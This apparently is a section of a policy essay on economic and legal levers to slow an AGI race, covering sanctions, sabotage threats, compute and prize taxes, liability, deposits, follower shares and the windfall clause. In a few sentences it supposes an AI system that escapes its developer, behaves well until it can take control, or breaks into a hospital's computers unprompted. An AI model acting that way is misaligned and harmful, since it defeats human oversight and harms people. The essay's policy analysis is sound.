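Iran's case shows why penalties have to end when a state complies. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits. A government that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to comply, and penalizing a country because it is a rival creates the same expectation.

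### Sharing technology in return for restraint

States can also reward a rival for not racing. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race between a leader and a laggard in which new technologies can harm everyone. The laggard gives up one line of research, and in return the leader shares some of its findings from other lines. This deal is based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members get help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons.

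Money alone may not stop a laggard from racing. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and carry on. If the leader pays in instalments, it will be tempted to stop once the laggard can no longer catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep it. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

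When the rewards for being first are high, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. The leader has no need to share anything with a laggard too far behind to pose much of a threat, and a laggard that is almost level may prefer to try to win.

With AI, it is difficult to find something to share. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a lively debate over whether help with civilian nuclear power did more harm than good by spreading knowledge useful for weapons. General methods for training AI would be even harder to confine to peaceful uses. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study transfers of technology with both civilian and military uses between countries that arm against each other. Such transfers have indirect effects on both countries as well as the direct benefit.

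A leader could instead offer access to its models or supervised computing, as MIRI suggests. This is safer, but the leader could cut off access at any time, just as it could break a promise to pay money. A bargain between the United States and China would therefore probably need to include some knowledge that neither side could withdraw.

### Threatening to disrupt a rival's project

Some proposals depend on force. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a standoff they called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The proposal by Scher and colleagues relies on a similar threat, since it would allow military strikes as a last resort.

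In theory this fixes both weaknesses of sanctions. The response comes before breakout and removes the gain itself, so it could deter even a state that thinks AGI would be decisive. It does not require the two sides to trust each other or sign anything.

A government would have to know when its rival was close to AGI, and nobody agrees on how to recognize that. Suppose one large AI project in fifty is dangerous, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the harmless ones. Only 27% of the alarms would be for dangerous projects, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless one. The country it attacked would know the project was harmless and might retaliate.

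Even a justified attack between nuclear powers could start a war worse than anything it prevented. A rival may treat the threat of attack as a bluff if the government making it seems unlikely to take that risk. If both sides take the threat seriously, each has reason to strike early, before the other can protect its project. MIRI cites the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. Sabotage slowed the programme without ending it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

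The threat also discourages openness. A state that publishes where its chips are and how far its models have advanced shows its rivals what to target, so it has good reason to hide its projects and spread them out. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring an inspection before anyone used force, and MIRI proposes inspections within 24 hours of a credible warning. If a state refused to admit the inspectors, others still wouldn't know whether it was hiding a dangerous AI project or ordinary military secrets.

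## Taxes on computing, research and profits

A government that wants its own developers to slow down could tax them. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that taxes can help when one person's activity harms others. Suppose a factory's smoke does $80 of damage to its neighbours for every tonne of goods it makes. If the government charges the owner $80 a tonne, the owner will keep making only the goods that earn more than $80 a tonne in profit before the tax. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax.

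In AGI development, the harm to be taxed is the danger that one developer's speed creates for everyone else. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey possible AI taxes and stress the choice of tax base, which is what the government measures and taxes, such as electricity, computing or profit. A tax slows a race only if it makes speed less worthwhile compared with caution, and even some very heavy taxes do not do this.

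### Taxing all of a developer's value or only the prize

Gan does not propose a tax, but one is easy to add to the model. Each of the three racing labs ends up with some ordinary value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times that amount. If a government takes half of both, it halves what a lab could win and what it would lose in a catastrophe. The lab's payoff falls by half at every possible speed, so the best speed stays the same. Even a 90% tax would leave the risk of catastrophe at 75%.

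Now suppose the government taxes only the prize, at two-thirds. The prize shrinks from three times a lab's ordinary value to just that value. Its share of the industry's total value, w, falls from 3/(3 + 3), or 0.50, to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Under the formula for a racing lab, Nr + k(N − 1)w, the cut in danger needed for the lab to accept another month of delay falls from 8.3% to 4.5%. Gan reports, as a check on the model, that the risk falls to 48.7% when the prize share is 0.25.

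| Tax | Prize's share of value (w) | Cut in danger that justifies a month's delay | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% of everything | 0.50 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Two-thirds of the prize | 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| All of the prize | 0 | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |

Even a tax that takes the whole prize leaves twice as much risk as a common rule would, because each lab still ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

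The tax on everything has no effect here partly because research costs the labs no money in Gan's model. In Tan's model, which includes a cost, leading beats following by 0.6 when AGI is worth 2 and costs 1 to build. If the government takes half of AGI's value and allows no deduction for the cost, leading becomes worse than following by 0.2, and the developer waits. If the developer can deduct its costs before paying the tax, leading is still better by 0.3. Companies can deduct most of their costs under ordinary profit taxes, so these taxes would probably do little to slow a race.

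An excess-profits tax, which applies only above some normal level of profit, would come closer to taxing the prize. Faivre and Cen regard such taxes mainly as a way to capture unusual gains, but in a race they could also change behaviour. The tax office would have to work out which profits came from being first, and a large company could report some of them under its advertising or phone business. Faivre and Cen mention one possible remedy, which is to make companies put their AI work in a separate subsidiary.

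Developers would also have to believe the government would collect the tax. A company that had just built AGI might have enough money and influence to get the law changed, so a legislature would need to pass the tax well before anyone built AGI.

### A tax on whoever builds AGI

The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) examined taxation in a model where teams spend money on research and may fail even without a rival, because AGI is hard to build. Each team wants the best possible chance of winning, as long as it expects to break even. Only the strongest team takes part, unless several are equally strong.

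If that team buys x units of research, it succeeds with probability ax/(b + x), where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b measures how hard the problem is. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of research costs c, so the team can afford a/c − b units. A tax at rate t on the prize reduces this to (1 − t)a/c − b.

For example, let a be 0.8, b be 1 and c be 0.2. Without a tax, the team buys 3 units and has a 60% chance of building AGI. With a 50% tax, it buys 1 unit and has a 40% chance. At 75%, it gives up. The tax reduces what the team buys in this model because the team cannot deduct its research spending.

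Naudé and Dimitri would set the tax rate according to how friendly the finished AGI is, from zero for the friendliest to 100% for the most dangerous. This would reward developers for taking care, but the government would need a reliable measure of friendliness, which nobody has. A sufficiently dangerous AGI might also leave no government to collect the tax. The government could instead tax developers during development based on safety test results, but the tests would have to be good enough to justify very different tax bills.

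Their other main proposal is public procurement, in which governments pay for AI research and set conditions in the contracts. A contract could require developers to build in certain constraints, or to cooperate instead of competing. Governments could also buy advanced systems that fall short of AGI, so teams that failed to build AGI would still earn something.

In the model, these smaller rewards increase research. If they add 0.1 to a, counting only the team's expected earnings, the team in the example buys 3.5 units instead of 3, and its chance of building AGI rises from 60% to 62%. Naudé and Dimitri welcome the extra investment because they expect it to improve the quality of the AGI and keep weaker teams out. But the formula doesn't include separate spending on safety, so it gives no reason to expect a safer AGI. A government that wanted to slow the race would do better to buy safety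 research, or tools for specific jobs that don't bring AGI closer.

### Making computing more expensive

A tax on computing or research is the most direct way to make faster AGI development more expensive. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists several things a government could tax, including the electricity that data centres use and the number of FLOPs each company performs.

Gan's formula suggests, roughly, that slowing three racing labs to the pace of a common rule would require a tax of about 2.7% of a lab's expected value for each month by which it brought AGI forward. A lab worth $500 billion would pay about $13 billion per month saved. By comparison, MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP implies that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so doubling that cost would add only $100 million. Developers use far more computing than goes into one final run, but the gap is still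 very large.

More expensive computing does not necessarily make AI safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models two developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. When the price rises, they buy less for both purposes. Their systems become less capable, which makes them easier to keep safe, but the developers also do less safety work.

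For identical developers, a higher price for computing reduces the risk of disaster only if θ is greater than α/β. Here α measures how strongly safety responds to the computing used for it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster halves its computing for both safety and performance, that chance rises to 85% when θ is 2 but falls to 77% when θ is 0.5.

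Nobody knows θ for systems close to AGI, and Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving many numerical examples rather than proving them. The condition is therefore best read as a warning that a computing tax could backfire. Exempting safety research from the tax would avoid much of the problem, because only work on performance would become more expensive. But developers would then have a reason to label performance research as safety work, and many experiments serve both purposes.

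Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidies that make computing cheaper for one developer. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. A small one may increase the danger by pushing the rival to neglect safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does usually helps, but subsidizing one that is only slightly more cautious often does harm. A government would therefore have to choose one developer and support it heavily, which would give that developer a great deal of power.

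Better algorithms would weaken a tax on computing just as they weaken a limit on it, so legislators would have to keep raising the rate. The tax would also encourage developers to look for more efficient methods.

The revenue could pay for safety research. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) adds such a scheme to Tan's model. A regulator helps developers share resources, taxes them according to how much this speeds them up, and spends the money on alignment research. Kapelko proves that the "suicide region", where developers race even though deploying AGI is a bad bet, eventually disappears. The proof requires that the alignment research not make AI more capable. This condition is hard to meet because methods for making models follow instructions also make them more useful.

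### Taxing the use of AI

Many recent proposals would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour charging the tax when a customer buys access to a model. This makes sense for raising money or discouraging companies from replacing workers with AI, but it's a poor way to slow a race to AGI because, as Faivre and Cen point out, it doesn't cover the training of new models. It could even speed up the race, since a lab that earns less from serving customers might move some of its computing from that work into research.

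The case for taxing use is stronger when the danger comes from how widely people adopt a technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to go back. Waiting is useful because each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology would reveal itself at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance at about 8%.

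The best policy is to introduce the technology first in industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. When possible damage is large and grows with the technology's abilities, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology too soon. Taxes can correct this if the rate differs by industry, but a single rate generally can't, because the industries that would do the most harm to society don't always have the most to lose themselves. If separate rates are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

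This is a good argument for keeping a new AI system out of power grids while schools or shops try it, but it is much less relevant to a race to AGI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves at the same rate however few industries use it, and only its use causes damage. An AGI that escaped from its developer's computers would do harm before any industry had adopted it. Slow adoption might still reduce the money available for research, but their model does not include that effect.

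### What governments tax now

No government appears to have adopted a tax designed to slow AGI development as of December 2026. Virginia came closest that year, when its legislators approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. According to *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly* (Scott, 2026), the tax was the cornerstone of a budget compromise, and by October the revenue was slow to arrive.

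An electricity tax would make little difference to a frontier developer. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days uses about 240 million kilowatt-hours, so each cent of tax per kilowatt-hour would add $2.4 million to a project whose chips cost about $3 billion. The tax would also fall equally on computing for training, answering customers and storing photographs.

On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that makes owners of large computing sites pay for the electricity service and infrastructure built for them, as EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Law Requiring Bitcoin Miners and AI Sites to Bear Assigned Grid Costs* (2026) reports. The law stops data centres from passing those costs to other electricity customers, but it does not charge them for the danger of the AI systems they train.

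Most American proposals have other aims too. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes several proposed taxes on usage, including a 3% levy on revenue that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested. Taxing every company's revenue at the same rate would resemble the tax on everything in Gan's model, though companies could not deduct their research costs.

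Existing tax law mostly encourages the race. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Many states also exempt data centres from sales taxes, and federal rules let companies deduct the cost of equipment early. Governments could therefore make computing more expensive without a new tax by withdrawing these breaks for the largest training sites. South Korea's "robot tax" on industrial robots, which Faivre and Cen discuss, was similarly a change to a tax credit for investment in automation.

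### Putting a price on catastrophe

A corrective tax should equal the harm that an activity does to others, but nobody can calculate that harm with any confidence for a dangerous training run. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the tax should be $100 billion for a run that adds one chance in a thousand of causing it, but only $1 billion for a run that adds one chance in 100,000. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by at least this factor of 100, and no sum of money adequately represents human extinction.

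Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that corrective taxes fall short of the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each of them believes. They recommend that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a controlled trial, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

A rough tax may still be better than none, since developers now pay nothing for catastrophic risk. But Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity can be safer than a price when going slightly too far would do great harm. If the government sets a tax too low, developers pay it and train the dangerous model, which is worse than losing some useful AI to a strict limit. This favours a common limit on the largest training runs, perhaps with a tax on development below it.

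### Who would avoid the tax, and who would come to need it

A developer can avoid a computing tax by training its models in another country. Irwin and colleagues would instead tax AI where people use it, regardless of where the company keeps its computers. Wossnig is less optimistic about token taxes. In a simulated economy that imports its AI, taxes on computing, tokens and corporate profits largely miss the licence fees that go to foreign owners. A tax on a foreign company's local sales, or on the payments it receives from abroad, does capture those fees.

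Several large markets working together could use such taxes to take part of a winner's excess profits, wherever the winner was based. Even countries without a frontier developer could then reduce the reward for winning. They would have to tax the winner more heavily than its rivals, since taking the same share from everyone might leave the race unchanged.

The richest companies could simply pay the taxes. Faivre and Cen see this as both a strength and a weakness of taxes, because developers keep the freedom to do things that are worth the harm. With AGI, it is mostly a weakness, since the developer is likely to be wrong about the danger. A tax that drove out poorer competitors would slow the race in Gan's model, but fewer people would then control AGI. Exempting small companies would keep more of them in business, but would also make the race faster.

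Companies would also lobby for low rates and generous exemptions. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas 41 of the 100 senators can block most other bills. But a later Congress could repeal the tax just as easily, and developers might keep racing in the hope that it would.

Taxes have the least effect on a race that governments are paying for. If a defence ministry runs the project, a tax only moves money from one part of the government to another, and a government can return a private company's tax payments through contracts. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, the tax works because teams have to break even, which a state that wanted AGI at any price would not have to do. Naudé and Dimitri thought coordinating AI taxes worldwide was perhaps not urgent, because only a handful of countries do most of the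 advanced research. But those countries include the United States and China, which are racing each other, so they would need to agree on a minimum rate and a ban on refunds.

A successful corrective tax also shrinks its own revenue, which creates a conflict of interest for a government that relies on the money. Virginia's budget now depends partly on data centres using a lot of electricity. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to help fund oversight, much as tobacco company fees help fund American tobacco regulation. An agency funded by a tax on training would lose income whenever developers trained less. Legislators could avoid this by setting the agency's budget separately and paying the tax revenue to the public in equal shares, although voters might then be unhappy when the race slowed and their payments shrank.

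## Liability, forfeitable deposits and sharing the winner's gains

A developer pays a tax whether or not its system ever hurts anyone, but under liability law it pays only after its system does harm, and it pays more for greater harm. Nobody has to estimate the danger in advance, and developers save money by making their systems safer. Only the developer that deployed the system pays. This matters in Tan's model because a catastrophe would hurt both developers equally, so they ignore it when choosing whether to lead or follow.

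### Damages that no company could pay

A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and no one could sue it after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion deploys a system with a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If removing the danger would cost $10 billion, the developer would save money by leaving it in place.

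Victims must also ordinarily show that the developer was negligent or that its product had a defect, which is hard when even the developer can't explain why a model acted as it did. Under strict liability, they need to show only that the system caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would let US states apply strict liability to catastrophic harm from frontier models. According to the institute's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), developers could not use contracts to make others cover their losses, and victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue.

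In Congress, two Democrats and a Republican have proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their outline, published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), includes civil penalties for violations and would let states adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, the hospital could presumably sue the developer even if it had never been the developer's customer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would also make it easier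 for third parties to sue.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead reduce liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer that was careless but not reckless might therefore have to compensate victims if it seriously injured 50 people, but not if it injured 500. Published safety plans are useful, but the bill would give up a lot to get them, because it would remove liability where developers already bear the smallest part of the harm they risk.

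The European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for liability rules after AI agents caused trouble, including during testing. A law that covered only commercial products would not apply to an AGI that escaped before release.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Strict liability makes it easier to win a case but doesn't help when the developer can't pay. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, suggested in 2024 that whenever a developer causes a smaller accident, courts could award punitive damages on top of compensation to cover the risk that the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

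For example, suppose that a certain kind of deployment has a one in ten chance of an accident costing $10 million and a one in a million chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion. The possible catastrophe adds $100 million of expected harm to each deployment. Courts can collect only from the one in ten deployments that end in an accident, so they would have to add $1 billion to each award to cover that expected harm.

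That award would be 100 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach even ten times the compensation, so judges might not allow it. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. A deeper problem is that the method relies on dangerous systems causing small accidents first. If an AGI behaved well until it could take control, there would be no earlier accident for a court to award damages for.

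Weil also wants governments to require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for systems that could do more harm. An insurer with its own money at stake would want to inspect a system and could charge more for a more dangerous one or refuse to cover it. The United States has regulated nuclear power in a similar way since 1957. Reactor operators have to buy insurance, and all of them contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability to roughly that amount. The Fukushima accident of 2011 cost Japan about ten times as much.

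*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the frontier companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. If three equal members shared the cost of a $30 billion accident, each would pay $10 billion, so two of them would have a strong interest in how carefully the third worked. But the company that caused the accident would pay only a third of what it would have paid alone. The scheme therefore makes sense only if the insurer charges riskier members more, or if the members enforce the standards on each other. No insurer, mutual or otherwise, can pay for a disaster that ruins all its owners at once.

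### A deposit before deployment

Tan would require a developer to put a large sum out of its own reach before deploying an AGI. The developer could place the money in escrow with an independent custodian, or in a legally separate company that issues a catastrophe bond. It would get the money back once it had deployed the system safely. If it deployed without an independent safety certificate, it would lose the money, even if the system turned out to be harmless.

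Insurers normally use catastrophe bonds to pass losses on to investors, who earn interest and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. An AI developer's bond has to put the developer's own capital at stake instead, as Tan intends. If outside investors put up the deposit, they would bear the loss, and the risk would affect the developer only through the interest they charged.

Tan calculates how large the penalty would have to be in the race between two developers. When the winner takes everything, a penalty F that the leader pays if its AGI goes wrong raises the value at which leading beats following to:

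(I + (1 − p)F) / p

In the running example, building AGI costs I = 1, it is safe with probability p = 0.8, and each developer would lose D = 10 in a catastrophe. A penalty of 20 raises the threshold from 1.25 to (1 + 0.2 × 20)/0.8 = 6.25, which is the threshold for a planner who counts both developers' losses. In general, the penalty must be 2D to match that planner's threshold, which Tan calls the "double liability rule". It would have to be larger if the planner also counted everyone else's losses.

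Smaller penalties still help. A penalty of 5, for example, doubles the threshold to 2.5. Even under the full penalty, a developer can still deploy at an expected loss to itself, because the penalty also raises its break-even point from 3.75 to 8.75. But if the AGI is worth between 6.25 and 8.75, somebody else receives the money the developer loses, and the two developers together come out ahead.

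Tan's formula doesn't quite match the deposit scheme. The formula charges the leader only if the AGI goes wrong, which has a 20% chance, whereas a developer that skips certification is certain to lose its deposit. A certain loss of 4 is the same average loss as a 20% chance of losing 20, so a deposit of 4 would be enough. The deposit would also deter a developer that expected any failure to kill everyone, which a fine due after human extinction would not.

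Tan also argues that ordinary penalties might prevent extinction. A developer can't tell in advance whether a flaw will cause a survivable disaster or an unsurvivable one, so fear of paying for the first kind should make it more careful about both. This is reasonable, but the penalty would have to be larger. If half of all failures left nobody alive to collect the penalty, the penalty for the other half would have to double, from 20 to 40.

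### Whether anyone could post the money

If building AGI cost $100 billion, the deposit of 4 would be $400 billion and the penalty of 20 would be $2 trillion, more than all but a handful of companies are worth. These sums also assume a catastrophe would cost each developer only $1 trillion. Tan concedes that nobody could post 2D if D were the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly as a target for severe but survivable disasters.

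A deposit that depends only on certification has to match just the expected harm, like a corrective tax, so it can be much smaller if the danger is small. For a system with a 20% chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, the deposit would be $20 trillion, and nobody could deploy, which is the right result for such a dangerous system. But a regulator that set the deposit before anyone had tested the system might set it that high for a safe one too, so it would have to adjust the amount as test results came in.

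A developer willing to skip certification might also refuse to pay the deposit, so regulators would do better to collect it before a large training run, when they could still withhold computing power. They would also have to decide when to return it, since a misaligned system might behave well for months or years.

Certification matters even more than the amount. Suppose 80% of submitted systems are safe, and the certifier passes 95% of those. If it also passes 10% of the dangerous ones, about 2.6% of certified systems will be dangerous. If it passes half of the dangerous ones, about 12% will be. Nobody has shown that current tests could do even that well for AGI.

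Developers could hire their own certifiers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that depends on its client for business may be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. The SAFE AI draft would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal deployment. These evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer for business, but their government might want a domestic company to win.

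### Giving the follower a share

Besides penalizing leading, governments could make following more attractive by guaranteeing the loser part of AGI's value. If the follower receives a share S, Tan's threshold for leading becomes I / (p(1 − 2S)). With S at 0.4, the threshold is 1/(0.8 × 0.2), or 6.25, the same as with the penalty of 20.

Tan's formula for the share gives the same answer:

S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D) = 2 / (1 + 4) = 0.4

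Under sharing, unlike under the penalty, a developer never has reason to deploy at an expected loss, because at S = 0.4 the leader's own break-even point is also 6.25. The necessary share also can't exceed a half, however bad the catastrophe. If D rose from 10 to 100, the penalty would have to rise from 20 to 200, but the share only from 40% to about 49%.

The share is still hard to set. If negotiators agreed on 40% because they thought D was 10, and it was really 100, the threshold would stay at 6.25 when it should be 51.25. Tan therefore recommends erring toward a larger share, since people can recover from a delay in reaching AGI but might not recover from deploying it too early. At an even split, neither developer would want to reach AGI first for the sake of the prize, and each could decide whether AGI was worth the danger.

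Governments could also combine the two methods. Each row of this table raises the threshold to 6.25:

| Follower's share of AGI's value | Penalty if the AGI goes wrong | Or: deposit at stake for skipping certification |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4 |
| 10% | 15 | 3 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 |
| 30% | 5 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Sharing would also help in a race with more competitors. In Gan's model of three labs, an agreement to split half the prize equally, whoever won, would reduce the risk as much as a tax of two-thirds of the prize.

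### The windfall clause

The best-known proposal for sharing the winner's gains is the windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI put forward in 2020. A company would promise to give away a large part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output. The promise would cost little to make, because most companies expect never to earn that much.

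Tan treats the windfall clause as a way to raise S, but the original proposal was meant to benefit humanity in general rather than the company's rivals. Giving money to the public discourages racing less than giving it to the follower, because it makes leading worse without making following better. To raise the threshold to 6.25, the winner would have to give away 80% of AGI's value if the money went to the public and the follower got nothing, compared with 40% if it went to the follower.

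A windfall clause shares profits, from which the winner has already deducted its costs. If a follower received 40% of the profit, it would in effect pay 40% of the cost too, and the threshold would stay at 1.25. The gain from leading would still shrink to a fifth of its former size, so a much smaller deposit would outweigh it. For an AGI worth 6.25, the deposit would fall from 4 to 0.8.

No frontier developer is known to have adopted a windfall clause in the form that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. The nearest thing was OpenAI's limit on its investors' returns. From 2019, its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to its non-profit parent rather than to rivals. OpenAI replaced the limit with ordinary shares when it restructured in 2025, which shows how easily a company can drop a promise of this kind before AGI is built.

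### When penalties suppress useful work

Penalties can also make developers too cautious. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines this with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well. Pairs of teams race through a series of development rounds. Safe teams pay for precautions, while unsafe teams skip them and work faster. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains.

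When the race is short and the final prize is large, the result depends on the chance of disaster. If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, there are three zones:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe team | Better for the teams as a group | What most teams do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skipping precautions | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Taking precautions | Skip them |
| Above 78% | Taking precautions | Take them |

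The first boundary is at one third because teams that all skip precautions earn 1.5 times as much per round, which just makes up for losing everything a third of the time. Regulation would improve matters only in the middle zone. Teams may even take more precautions than is good for them as a group in a long race, where they earn most of their money from products along the way.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a race in which safe teams can respond to their rivals' behaviour. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either response reduces their own speed.

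In the middle zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe work more than rewards did, and it could help even when it slowed the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards did better only when they set the giver back a lot but helped the recipient much more. Below 33%, very effective punishment stopped teams from taking risks that were worth taking, which rewards did not do. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are safer when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that strong penalties suit technologies such as new aircraft, where people know early that the risk is high.

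*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarizes a possible compromise. Teams choose whether to promise to work safely, and only those that break their promise face a penalty. In the model, this greatly reduces unsafe work in the middle zone without discouraging worthwhile risks. The scheme has a gap when applied to AGI, because the most reckless developer can decline to promise anything.

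These models are a poor guide to catastrophes. In them, a team can lose at most what it has won, and nobody outside the race gets hurt. A system with a 20% chance of disaster therefore falls in the zone where skipping precautions is best for the group. In Tan's example, with the same 20% chance, AGI has to be worth more than six times its cost before deploying it benefits even the two developers. The 2019 results hold when the teams share a setback, but they still leave out harm to everyone else. Han and colleagues' warning about excessive punishment applies much more to a flawed chatbot than to a system that might escape human control.

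Their rewards would also need to change for AGI. Speeding up a safe team does no harm in their model, but in Gan's model speed itself creates the danger. A government that wanted to reward careful developers should offer money or public contracts rather than more computing power.

### Why a state project might ignore both

A company has to obey courts and regulators, but a government building AGI for itself could exempt its project from certification. It could also take back a deposit held in its own treasury, so the money would have to be held in another country. Other governments can freeze money held abroad, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but that loss did not make Russia withdraw.

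Tan recognizes that a developer might regard a lost deposit as a fair price for dominating its rivals. If AGI is worth 20 and the winner takes everything, leading is worth 15 more than following, so a deposit smaller than 15 would not deter the developer. If the follower received 40% of AGI's value, leading would be worth only 2.2 more. Deposits between states are therefore unlikely to work unless the winner shares some of its gains.

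Better monitoring makes it more urgent to share the winner's gains. Tan argues that inspections would calm the early part of a race, because a state that knew its rival was years behind could take the time to be careful. Near the end, inspections could intensify the race, because a state that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out its own unsafe AGI rather than lose everything. A guaranteed share of the gains would give it less reason to do so.

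The guarantee is hard to make believable, because by the time the share came due, the winner might be too powerful for anyone to force it to pay. As in the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, the follower would be safer with something it already held, such as copies of the research.

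## Which kinds of AI each lever favours

Developers who can no longer profit from one kind of AI will usually build another. American fuel-economy rules show how this can go wrong. They have been looser for light trucks than for cars since the 1970s, and carmakers responded partly by selling more vehicles that counted as trucks. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small family car, to qualify as one. Cheap petrol and changing tastes encouraged the same shift, so it is hard to say how much of it the rules caused. The effect of a new AI rule would be similarly hard to measure, because developers already have commercial reasons to do most of what the rule might push them toward.

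### Caps on training

A developer that can't train a larger model can let a smaller one work longer on each answer. Ord (2025) estimates in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that using ten times as much computing per answer improves a model about as much as using five times as much computing to train it. To make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^26, a developer would need roughly 700 times as much computing per answer, which would raise the cost of a one-cent answer to about $7.

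Many methods of this kind stop helping beyond some point, but developers keep pushing that point back. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The extra computing helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Much of AI research is programming, so a training cap might favour systems that are especially good at improving AI.

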